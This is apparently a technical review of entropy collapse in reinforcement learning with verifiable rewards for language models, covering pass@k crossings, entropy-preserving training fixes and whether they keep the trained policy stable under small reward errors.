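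With that many attempts, a model can reach the right answer by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read each model's working for the hardest school maths problems it had solved in the GSM8K dataset. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model to 23 of its 25, so luck explains little of the result on GSM8K.

They also tested whether low entropy was responsible by raising the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so low entropy explains only part of the loss. Raising the temperature doesn't change how the model ranks tokens, so it can't undo a change in which tokens the model prefers.

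GRPO with a KL penalty (β = 0.001) had similar single-attempt accuracy to GRPO without one, but much lower pass@128. This is surprising because a pull towards the base model should, if anything, preserve the base model's coverage. The comparison appears to rest on one run per setting, so the difference may be due to chance.

Ba, Zheng and colleagues compared GRPO with evolution strategies in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026), using the same amount of computation for each. After training on GSM8K, the GRPO models scored lower than their starting models at both 16 and 32 attempts in 15 of 18 comparisons. Evolution strategies raised the average score at 1, 16 and 32 attempts, though GRPO gained more at one attempt.

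In the run that Ba and colleagues tracked, entropy fell substantially under GRPO and changed little under evolution strategies. They measured this on GPQA, a set of four-option science questions. Random guessing would score 99% with 16 attempts per question, so a lower pass@16 may only mean that the model guesses less. Their result on MATH-500 is better evidence because guessing is much harder there. GRPO again raised accuracy at one attempt and lowered it at 16 and 32, while evolution strategies raised all three.

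### How solid are the crossings?

Many published pass@k crossings are too uncertain to prove that the base model overtakes the trained model at larger k. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, points out that estimates for neighbouring values of k reuse the same responses, so separate error bars at each k can't establish that two curves cross. Yang instead looked for strong evidence of both a lead for the trained model at small k and a deficit at larger k on the same problems.

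The test covered nine public models, with responses limited to between 3,000 and 16,000 tokens. Only one passed, narrowly, and it failed after correction for multiple tests. Four of the nine had also been used by Yue and colleagues, and all four appear to fall behind somewhere between 25 and 74 attempts. But failing the test doesn't show that a model keeps its lead. For one of the nine, Yang estimates that testing on 1,000 problems would detect the loss only about a fifth of the time.

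The token limit can also create or hide a crossing. At 8,000 tokens, the limit cut off 30.6% of the responses from one base model but only 12.2% of those from DeepScaleR, a model trained from it. Most unfinished responses count as wrong, so the base model looked worse than it was. DeepScaleR stayed ahead at 8,000 tokens but fell behind at 32,000 on the same problems.

Yang then tested four models, with a limit of 32,000 tokens, on 1,060 competition problems that were not in DeepScaleR's training set. The changes are in percentage points relative to the base model.

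| Trained model | Parameters | Change at 1 attempt | Change at 128 attempts | Clear crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 1.5 billion | +7.6 | −2.0 | yes |
| ProRL | 1.5 billion | +11.4 | −2.1 | yes |
| AceReason-Nemotron | 7 billion | +5.3 | +0.8 | no |
| Skywork-OR1 | 7 billion | +3.7 | −0.1 | no |

ProRL argued that the crossings result from too little training, and that longer training widens coverage. Its own model is evidence against this on competition maths, although the model's loss of coverage is small and the claim may still hold for other kinds of problem. The two larger models show that a crossing isn't inevitable.

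### Why some problems become unsolvable

Most hard problems became easier with training. According to Yang, the trained models do worse when allowed many attempts because of 2% to 3% of the problems that the base model could solve. For example, the base model solved each of two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts, while ProRL solved one in 105 attempts and the other in none. On the problems they could no longer solve, the trained models settled on a single wrong answer, often the base model's most common answer. Most of these problems remained unsolved even when the models were given up to 4,096 tokens of correct working.

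Yang also trained four GRPO models from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, one of them with a weak KL penalty. On 3,000 new problems, all four fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts per problem and were still behind at 4,096. A version trained by supervised fine-tuning stayed ahead throughout.

A model can become less able to solve some problems this way because it uses the same methods on many problems. Suppose method A solves 90 of 100 problems and method B solves 20, including the 10 that A can't. Each method always works on the problems it can solve. If training raises A's share of attempts from 50% to 99%, single-attempt accuracy rises from 55% to 89%. But on the 10 problems that need B, the success rate per attempt falls from 50% to 1%, and pass@64 over the whole set drops from 100% to 95%.

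*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves that, under two assumptions, the base model always overtakes the trained one in pass@k if k is large enough. The assumptions are roughly that improving on some problems means getting worse on others, and that the hardest problem can be solved only by methods that training makes rarer. If every problem has a backup method that keeps enough probability, the base model need not overtake the trained one. The subtitle, "Every pass@1 Gain Has a pass@k Price", is therefore stronger than the theorem.

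### Confidence and later training

Low entropy also makes a model's confidence less informative about whether its response is correct. Jin and colleagues compared the average log-probability per token of correct and wrong responses. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally gave correct responses higher probabilities than wrong ones. GRPO raised the probabilities of both and narrowed the gap between them.

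They then varied the entropy bonus. A coefficient of −0.001, which pushes entropy down, made the problem worse, while coefficients of 0.001 and 0.002 reduced it. Changing entropy deliberately gives better evidence of cause than a correlation would. However, log-probability per token doesn't strictly measure calibration, which means that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. The result matters most to people who use the model's confidence to choose between responses or to reject doubtful ones.

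A model with little entropy may also be harder to train on a new task. Petrenko and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on competition maths and then AppWorld, and in the reverse order, with three seeds each. In both orders, the GRPO models did much worse in the second stage than models trained with DAPO or REPO-R, which had kept more entropy.

Part of that gap may come from the algorithm. Each model probably kept its own algorithm in the second stage, which would have put GRPO at a disadvantage on AppWorld because it also does worse there from a fresh start. Training all the first-stage models with the same algorithm in the second stage would separate the two effects.

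### Lowering entropy on purpose

Several papers from 2025 found that training a model to reduce its entropy raised accuracy, which suggests that low entropy is not harmful in itself. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) reports that a few steps of this training on a single problem, without its answer, matched or beat reinforcement learning with large datasets. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) found gains across several model families without using a verifier. The largest gains were in models such as Qwen2.5-Math-7B that had scored close to zero because they often failed to follow instructions.

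Sharpening, or making the model more certain, helps when the right answer is already the most likely. If the model gives the right answer 60% of the time, sharpening can raise that to 100%. If a wrong answer is the most likely, sharpening removes the right one.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, tested how long the gains last. One of their rewards was simply the negative of a response's average token entropy,

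$$
r(y)=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}H_t,
$$

and two others also rewarded confidence. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 steps and then declined, sometimes below its starting level. Some runs collapsed entirely. The training included a KL penalty with β = 0.005, which evidently wasn't enough to prevent the decline. Qwen2.5-Math was an exception and kept improving.

Much of the early gain was a matter of format. The table shows how many MATH-500 problems Qwen2.5-3B solved.

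| Training steps | Correct and in the required format | Correct in any format |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 261 |

(The paper prints 235 for the last figure, but its breakdown by format adds up to 261.) In the first 20 steps, the model learned to present its answers properly but solved no more problems, and after that it solved fewer.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to overconfidence. Words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark a change of direction in the reasoning, became rarer during training. Models already tuned to follow instructions gained little. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues blended the weights of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in different proportions. Blends with an initial entropy of at least 0.49 nats improved, while those at 0.44 or less barely did. They conclude that the method works because of high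 initial entropy, but the low-entropy blends probably also needed less help with format.

### What entropy adds together

Yu and colleagues explain these mixed results by splitting entropy according to what the model is uncertain about. If the verifier accepts a response with probability p, the entropy of whole responses is exactly

$$
H(Y)=h(p)+p\,H(Y\mid\text{correct})+(1-p)\,H(Y\mid\text{wrong}),
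$$

where $h(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$. The three terms are the uncertainty about success, the variety among correct responses and the variety among wrong ones, each variety weighted by how often the model produces that kind of response.

Suppose a model succeeds 25% of the time, with 60 nats of entropy among its correct responses and 100 among its wrong ones. Its total entropy is 0.56 + 15 + 75, or about 90.6 nats. If training raises its success rate to 95% and leaves the entropy within each group unchanged, the total falls by 31%, to 62.2 nats, only because the model fails less often.

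The variety among correct responses splits again, into differences of method and differences of wording within a method:

$$
H(Y\mid\text{correct})=H(Z)+\mathbb{E}_Z\big[H(Y\mid Z)\big],
$$

where Z is the method. (Yu and colleagues first set aside responses that reach the right answer through invalid reasoning.) Three equally common methods contribute only 1.1 nats. If the model in the example dropped two of them and its wording stayed as varied, total entropy would fall by less than 2%. A model could therefore lose most of its methods without any visible change in the logged curve.

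The logged per-token average splits in a similar way, but without the h(p) term. Wrong responses had higher token entropy than correct ones at all 12 endpoints examined in the trained models. This was also true when Yu and colleagues compared correct and wrong responses to the same questions, and the difference was too large to attribute to chance at all but two endpoints, both GTPO models. Part of the usual fall in entropy during training therefore probably occurs because correct responses replace wrong ones.

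### Six objectives at two sizes

Yu and colleagues grouped valid correct responses by core strategy, checked the grouping against human judgments, and calculated an effective number of methods, $e^{H(Z)}$, where $H(Z)$ is the entropy of the strategy shares. Three methods used 50%, 30% and 20% of the time count as 2.8 methods. If training changes the shares to 80%, 15% and 5%, they count as 1.8, so the model has kept 66% of its variety.

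The experiments trained Qwen2.5 models on 8,000 problems for one pass, with one seed per run. Accuracy is the share of MATH-500 problems answered correctly, with one response per problem generated by always choosing the most likely token.

| Objective | Accuracy, 3B | pass@64, 3B | Variety kept, 3B | Accuracy, 7B | pass@64, 7B | Variety kept, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 48.6% | 92.8% | 100% | 36.0% | 94.8% | 100% |
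| GRPO | 63.8% | 93.0% | 94.2% | 71.8% | 93.0% | 89.6% |
| DAPO | 64.4% | 91.2% | 91.1% | 77.2% | 92.6% | 88.8% |
| Clip-Cov | 65.4% | 93.2% | 96.0% | 72.8% | — | 93.5% |
| KL-Cov | 62.6% | 93.6% | 94.8% | 68.6% | 94.0% | 92.3% |
| EP-GRPO | 61.4% | 93.2% | 99.9% | 73.2% | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| GTPO | 61.0% | 85.6% | 83.7% | 71.0% | 89.6% | 85.9% |

(The Clip-Cov figures at 7B come from a checkpoint before that run failed.)

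The objectives' ranking by entropy did not match their ranking by accuracy. GTPO scored 61.0% and 71.0%, far above the untrained models, even though its entropy was close to zero for most of training. At 3B, Clip-Cov ended with some of the lowest entropy and the highest accuracy, while KL-Cov kept more entropy late in training but scored lower. However, accuracy was measured with the models always choosing the most likely token, so it doesn't depend directly on how much probability the other tokens have.

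Jin and colleagues, who sampled their responses, also found no general relationship. The rank correlation between entropy and single-attempt accuracy ranged from −0.89 on LiveCodeBench to +0.63 on a test of instruction following. The correlation between entropy and pass@64 was positive on all five maths benchmarks, ranging from 0.13 to 0.59.

Every trained model that Yu and colleagues could assess lost some variety in its correct solutions. The drop ranged from 0.1% to 16.3% for 3B models and from 3.8% to 14.1% for 7B models. With one seed, the smallest drop can't be distinguished from zero, but GTPO had the largest drop at both sizes and also the lowest pass@64.

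Models that kept more variety generally had higher pass@64. The rank correlation was 0.81 across six models at 3B and 1.0 across five at 7B. Yu and colleagues call this exploratory. Four of the six 3B models lie within 0.6 points of each other on pass@64, or three problems out of 500. The results also come from a single model family, and a language model judged whether the reasoning was valid.

### Which loss matters for which use?

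Someone who reads a single answer loses nothing when a model drops failed approaches, alternative wordings or even alternative correct methods. If training makes the model settle on a wrong answer, the error already shows up in ordinary accuracy.

When a model has many attempts and a reliable checker, such as a set of unit tests, it needs to keep some chance of solving each hard problem. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) notes that repeated attempts help most on problems at the edge of a model's ability and add little where its first answer is already right. Having several methods for the same problem doesn't in itself raise pass@k, because pass@k depends only on each attempt's chance of success, but losing a method does harm when another problem depends on it.

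Rare correct answers are much less useful without a checker. A correct answer that appears in 14 of 128 attempts loses a majority vote to any wrong answer that appears more often. Choosing the most probable response doesn't depend on rare correct answers either, but it relies on correct responses being more probable than wrong ones, and that gap narrowed as entropy collapsed.

Further training with GRPO depends on uncertainty about whether the model will succeed, the h(p) term. Someone who wants a single answer would prefer this term to be zero. On a new task where the model nearly always fails, variety among the failures may also matter, because a first success has to differ from the failed attempts.

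## Do entropy-preserving fixes restore continuity?

Most entropy-preserving fixes do not restore continuity. An entropy bonus or a KL penalty makes the optimal policy continuous if its coefficient stays at a fixed positive value. Changes to clipping or token weights do not guarantee this, and a minimum entropy level only makes jumps in the optimal policy smaller. Rewarding variety among whole responses makes the choice between methods continuous, but not the choice between two wordings of the same method.

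This classification follows from the objectives and is not a published result. It concerns the policy each fix would reach with exact gradients and unlimited training. In the earlier example, a sound method A earns 0.80, and a marking error raises the reward of a shortcut B from 0.79 to 0.81. The table treats each method as a single response with a fixed reward and assumes the reference model uses the two equally often.

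| Fix | Probability of A, correct marking | Probability of A, with the error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| Entropy bonus or KL penalty, coefficient fixed at 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.475 |
| Clip-Higher, Clip-Cov, STEER or KL-Cov | 1 | 0 |
| REPO-R | almost 1 | almost 0 |
| Entropy floor of 0.50 nats | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| KL limit of 0.19 nats | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Reward for variety within pairs of responses | 0.503 | 0.497 |

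### A fixed coefficient

The bound ε/(2β) also applies to an entropy bonus, with the bonus coefficient α in place of β. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) treats the bonus as a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy.

For the guarantee to hold, the reference policy must stay fixed too, and the algorithm must not divide advantages by their standard deviation.

The guarantee is also weak at the coefficients that work in practice. On He and colleagues' checkpoint, any workable entropy coefficient lay between 0.0001 and 0.0005. In that range, the bound is informative only for reward errors below a limit of 0.0002 to 0.001, depending on the coefficient.

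### Fixes that only change the path

Clip-Higher changes how fast the policy moves but not where it ends up. At the start of each round, every probability ratio is 1, so nothing is clipped and the update raises A's probability, however small its lead. Clipping can stop this increase partway through the round, but with exact gradients it never reverses it. A's probability therefore keeps rising until it reaches 1, and after the marking error B's does the same.

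Clip-Cov, STEER and positive-advantage reweighting reduce or remove parts of the push. Even without any positive advantages, B's negative advantage still lowers B's probability and so raises A's. When several responses tie for best, these weights can influence which one takes over, but a small error can still determine the outcome.

KL-Cov adds a KL term, but its reference policy changes every round. If KL-Cov penalized every token with β = 1 and each round reached its optimum, the result after 1,000 rounds would be the same as with a fixed reference and β = 0.001.

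Of the two versions of REPO, only REPO-D restores continuity. It is an entropy bonus, so with a fixed coefficient ζ it gives A a probability of $1/(1+e^{-\Delta/\zeta})$, where Δ is A's lead. REPO-R multiplies its correction by the size of the advantage, which shrinks along with the lead. Setting the average update to zero shows that the policy stops moving only when the worse response has a probability of about $e^{-1/\zeta}$, or two in a billion at ζ = 0.05. This probability doesn't depend on the lead, so an arbitrarily small error can still reverse the policy almost completely.

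REPO-R behaves more like a bonus if each method sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, because the advantages of individual responses then stay large even when the two methods have the same average reward. But the strength of this implicit bonus depends on how much the rewards vary, and Petrenko and colleagues' controller also changes ζ during training.

Sampling noise also makes the effects of clipping harder to interpret, because clipping can raise or lower entropy even when the rewards carry no information. Small changes in the clipping limits can change the result. When He and colleagues made four updates per batch, raising the upper limit to 1.25 or 1.265 prevented an early collapse and improved test scores. At 1.28, entropy rose sharply and scores didn't improve. In *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, entropy rose throughout training with a lower limit of 0.9 but fell to nearly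 zero with a limit of 0.8 or less. Neither experiment bounds how far a reward error could move the final policy.

### An entropy floor

An entropy floor keeps the policy's entropy at or above a chosen level. With two responses, A and B, and a floor of 0.50 nats, A can have a probability of at most 0.8, since a split of 0.8 and 0.2 has an entropy of 0.50 nats. The optimal policy gives A a probability of 0.8 whether its reward is higher than B's by 0.1 or by 0.000001. If an error makes B's reward higher, the optimal policy gives B 0.8 and A 0.2.

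| Entropy floor (nats) | Probability of A when A leads | Probability of A when B leads | Size of the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.08 |

The jump disappears only when the required entropy is log 2 (0.693 nats), which forces the policy to use both responses equally often regardless of the reward.

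The same reasoning applies whenever k responses tie for the highest reward. A policy that uses only these responses has entropy of at most log k, reached when it gives them equal probability. If the entropy floor is below log k, many policies earn the highest reward and satisfy the floor. An arbitrarily small error can favour any one of them, so the optimum jumps. If the floor is at least log k, only one policy is optimal. Berge's maximum theorem, which Xu applies to the set of best tokens, then implies that the optimum is continuous at that reward.

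This is weaker than the guarantee from a fixed coefficient. In the example, A is the only best response under correct marking, so k is 1 and even a floor of zero satisfies the condition, yet the marking error still reverses the policy.

Verifiable rewards make k very large. Suppose a correct 500-token solution has 200 positions where either of two words would work. Then there are $2^{200}$ equally good responses, so log k is 139 nats, or 0.28 nats per token, which is already above He and colleagues' target of 0.2.

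A verifier that checks only the final answer gives the same reward to far more responses than that. It accepts almost any 490 tokens followed by ten that state the right answer. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, log k is then about 5,840 nats, or 11.7 nats per token. An entropy floor high enough to restore continuity would make the model write almost random text before each answer. Any floor above log k would also force the model to give some wrong answers, because log k is the highest entropy it can have while giving only correct ones.

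### Why a penalty differs from a constraint

A penalty on low entropy has a fixed weight and lets the amount of entropy vary, so when A's lead is very small, the penalty keeps the policy close to an even split. A floor instead sets a minimum entropy, and the effective weight shrinks along with A's lead, so the policy always goes as far towards A as the floor allows.

In the example, an entropy floor of 0.50 nats gives the same optimum as an entropy bonus whose coefficient α satisfies $e^{\Delta/\alpha}=4$, the ratio of the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. So α = Δ/log 4, which is 0.0072 for a lead Δ of 0.01 and 0.00072 for a lead of 0.001. As the lead approaches zero, so does α, and the bound ε/(2α) grows without limit.

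An adaptive coefficient has the same problem as an entropy floor because it enforces one. The rule from He and colleagues switches the entropy bonus off whenever entropy is above the target. If tied responses alone keep entropy that high, nothing in the objective prevents a small error from determining which one the policy favors. Luo and colleagues' token weights and Entrocraft's filter also switch on and off according to entropy, and Kakkar and colleagues' KL schedule ends at zero, so none of them provides a bound.

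A minimum coefficient would make the adaptive rule continuous in this example. If α can rise to keep entropy at the floor but cannot fall below $\alpha_{\min}$, A's probability is $1/(1+e^{-\Delta/\alpha_{\min}})$ when the lead is small and stops changing when it reaches 0.8 or 0.2. With $\alpha_{\min}$ = 0.0005, the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.8 as the lead goes from −0.0007 to +0.0007. However, a permanent bonus of 0.0005 eventually ruined the model in He and colleagues' test. A safe minimum for that model would have to be smaller, which would make the change in probability even more abrupt.

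### A hard limit on KL divergence

A hard KL limit lets the policy change freely as long as its KL divergence from the reference stays within a fixed bound. With two responses and a reference that gives each a probability of 0.5, that divergence equals log 2 minus the policy's entropy. A KL limit of 0.19 nats is therefore the same constraint as an entropy floor of 0.50 nats, and it produces the same jump in probability from 0.8 to 0.2.

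For other references, the condition depends on p, the total probability that the reference model gives to the highest-scoring responses. The always-correct policy closest to the reference keeps these responses in their original proportions, and its KL divergence from the reference is log(1/p). When several responses tie for best, the optimum is continuous only if the limit is at most log(1/p). Above that, the policy can shift probability between the tied responses without losing reward, and a tiny error determines which way it shifts.

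If the reference model solves a problem a quarter of the time, log(1/p) is 1.39 nats. A limit of 1 nat satisfies the condition, but it also caps the success rate at about 91%. If the reference solves the problem half of the time, log(1/p) is only 0.69 nats, so the same limit allows a perfect score and continuity is lost. A limit of 1 nat therefore preserves continuity only on problems that the reference solves no more than 37% of the time. Except when the limit equals log(1/p), it preserves continuity only if it also prevents the model from solving the problem every time.

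This condition is easy to miss because the constrained and penalized problems usually have solutions with the same formula. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) states that the best policy under a KL limit is unique and belongs to an exponential family. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) derives the exponential form by assuming that the constraint is active, meaning that the best policy reaches the KL limit. That assumption fails when a problem is easy for the reference model and the limit is loose.

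### Rewarding variety among responses

Multiplying a set's average reward by its variety, as Poly-EPO does, curves the objective much as a penalty does. Suppose each set is a pair, and its variety is the number of distinct methods divided by two. The average score is then highest when A's probability is

$$
\frac{r_A}{r_A+r_B},
$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards for the two methods. The marking error moves this from 0.503 to 0.497, a smaller change than with a KL penalty of β = 0.1.

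The continuity applies only to differences that the variety measure recognizes. If method A has two wordings and one earns a slightly higher reward, always using that wording raises the average reward without reducing measured variety, so the optimum still jumps between wordings. It would also jump between two methods that the judge mistook for one.

### Optimal policies and real runs

A run can move away from the regularized optimum even if it starts there. With random rewards and a positive β, the reference model is the only optimal policy, and training starts from it. Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct under these conditions with β = 0.001, and the clipping limits still pushed entropy in the same directions they had found without a KL penalty. The bound describes the optimum and does not cover such effects of the algorithm.

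Runs also stop early, which restrains the policy for a while even without a penalty. Chen and colleagues cite a lower bound for standard softmax policy gradients in which the convergence constants depend exponentially on the number of states and the length of the task. If language models behave at all similarly, that restraint could last a long time.

Language models also can't represent every possible policy, because the same weights determine the responses to all prompts. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that maximizing the penalized reward over a restricted family selects the member with the smallest KL divergence from the ideal optimum. Even if the ideal optimum moves smoothly, that nearest member can jump. In the example, if a model could produce only 0.9 or 0.1 as the probability of A, its best choice would switch from 0.9 to 0.1 when the ideal probability changed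 from 0.525 to 0.475. How often such jumps occur in large models is unknown.

A policy can respond smoothly to changes in the reward and still be bad if the reward is wrong. Suppose A deserves a reward of 1 and B deserves 0.5, but the verifier gives both 1. With β = 0.1 and an even reference, the trained policy uses each half of the time, while the optimal policy for the true reward would use A 99.3% of the time. The trained policy is stable, since a further error of 0.01 in B's favour would change A's share by only about 2.5 points. But its penalized score under the true reward is 0.18 below the best possible, by the earlier identity for the penalized objective, which *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) also derives.

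### Do the fixes make repeated runs more alike?

Xu suggests that noise from sampling and small-batch updates is a constant disturbance that can tip a policy between nearly equal options and make repeated runs differ. If so, a fix that restored continuity might also make runs with different seeds more alike. Comparing seeds is only an indirect test, because the reward stays the same across runs. The studies also mostly report accuracy, which can hide differences in behaviour.

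By that measure, a fix has little variation to remove. Three GRPO runs in *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) averaged 50.2%, 50.2% and 49.5% over six maths benchmarks. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compared GRPO with VEPO, an entropy-based method, using three seeds each. VEPO scored about 2 points higher with every seed, but its scores varied about as much as GRPO's between seeds. The standard deviation was 0.46 points for GRPO and 0.60 for VEPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 0.44 and 0.40 on a 7-billion-parameter one. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) also found little variation across three seeds on Qwen3-4B, for GRPO and the five other methods it tested.

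The differences are larger when the models get many attempts. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and with Cue-GRPO, which gives more credit to rarer correct solutions. The figures are for AIME problems.

| Seed | GRPO, pass@1 | Cue-GRPO, pass@1 | GRPO, pass@256 | Cue-GRPO, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8.4% | 8.3% | 43.3% | 46.7% |
| 42 | 7.6% | 8.6% | 47.8% | 52.2% |
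| 123 | 8.7% | 8.2% | 44.4% | 46.7% |

Cue-GRPO had a higher pass@256 than GRPO with every seed, but its results varied at least as much, spanning 5.5 points compared with GRPO's 4.5. Some of that variation is measurement noise, because pass@256 was estimated from only 256 responses per problem.

Stable entropy doesn't guarantee that runs develop in the same way, either. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on school maths problems with two seeds. Token entropy fell from 0.72 to about 0.11 nats in the first 120 steps and stayed there for the remaining 80. One run peaked at 55.3% accuracy at step 150 and then lost 3.3 points, while the other peaked at 53.6% at the last step.
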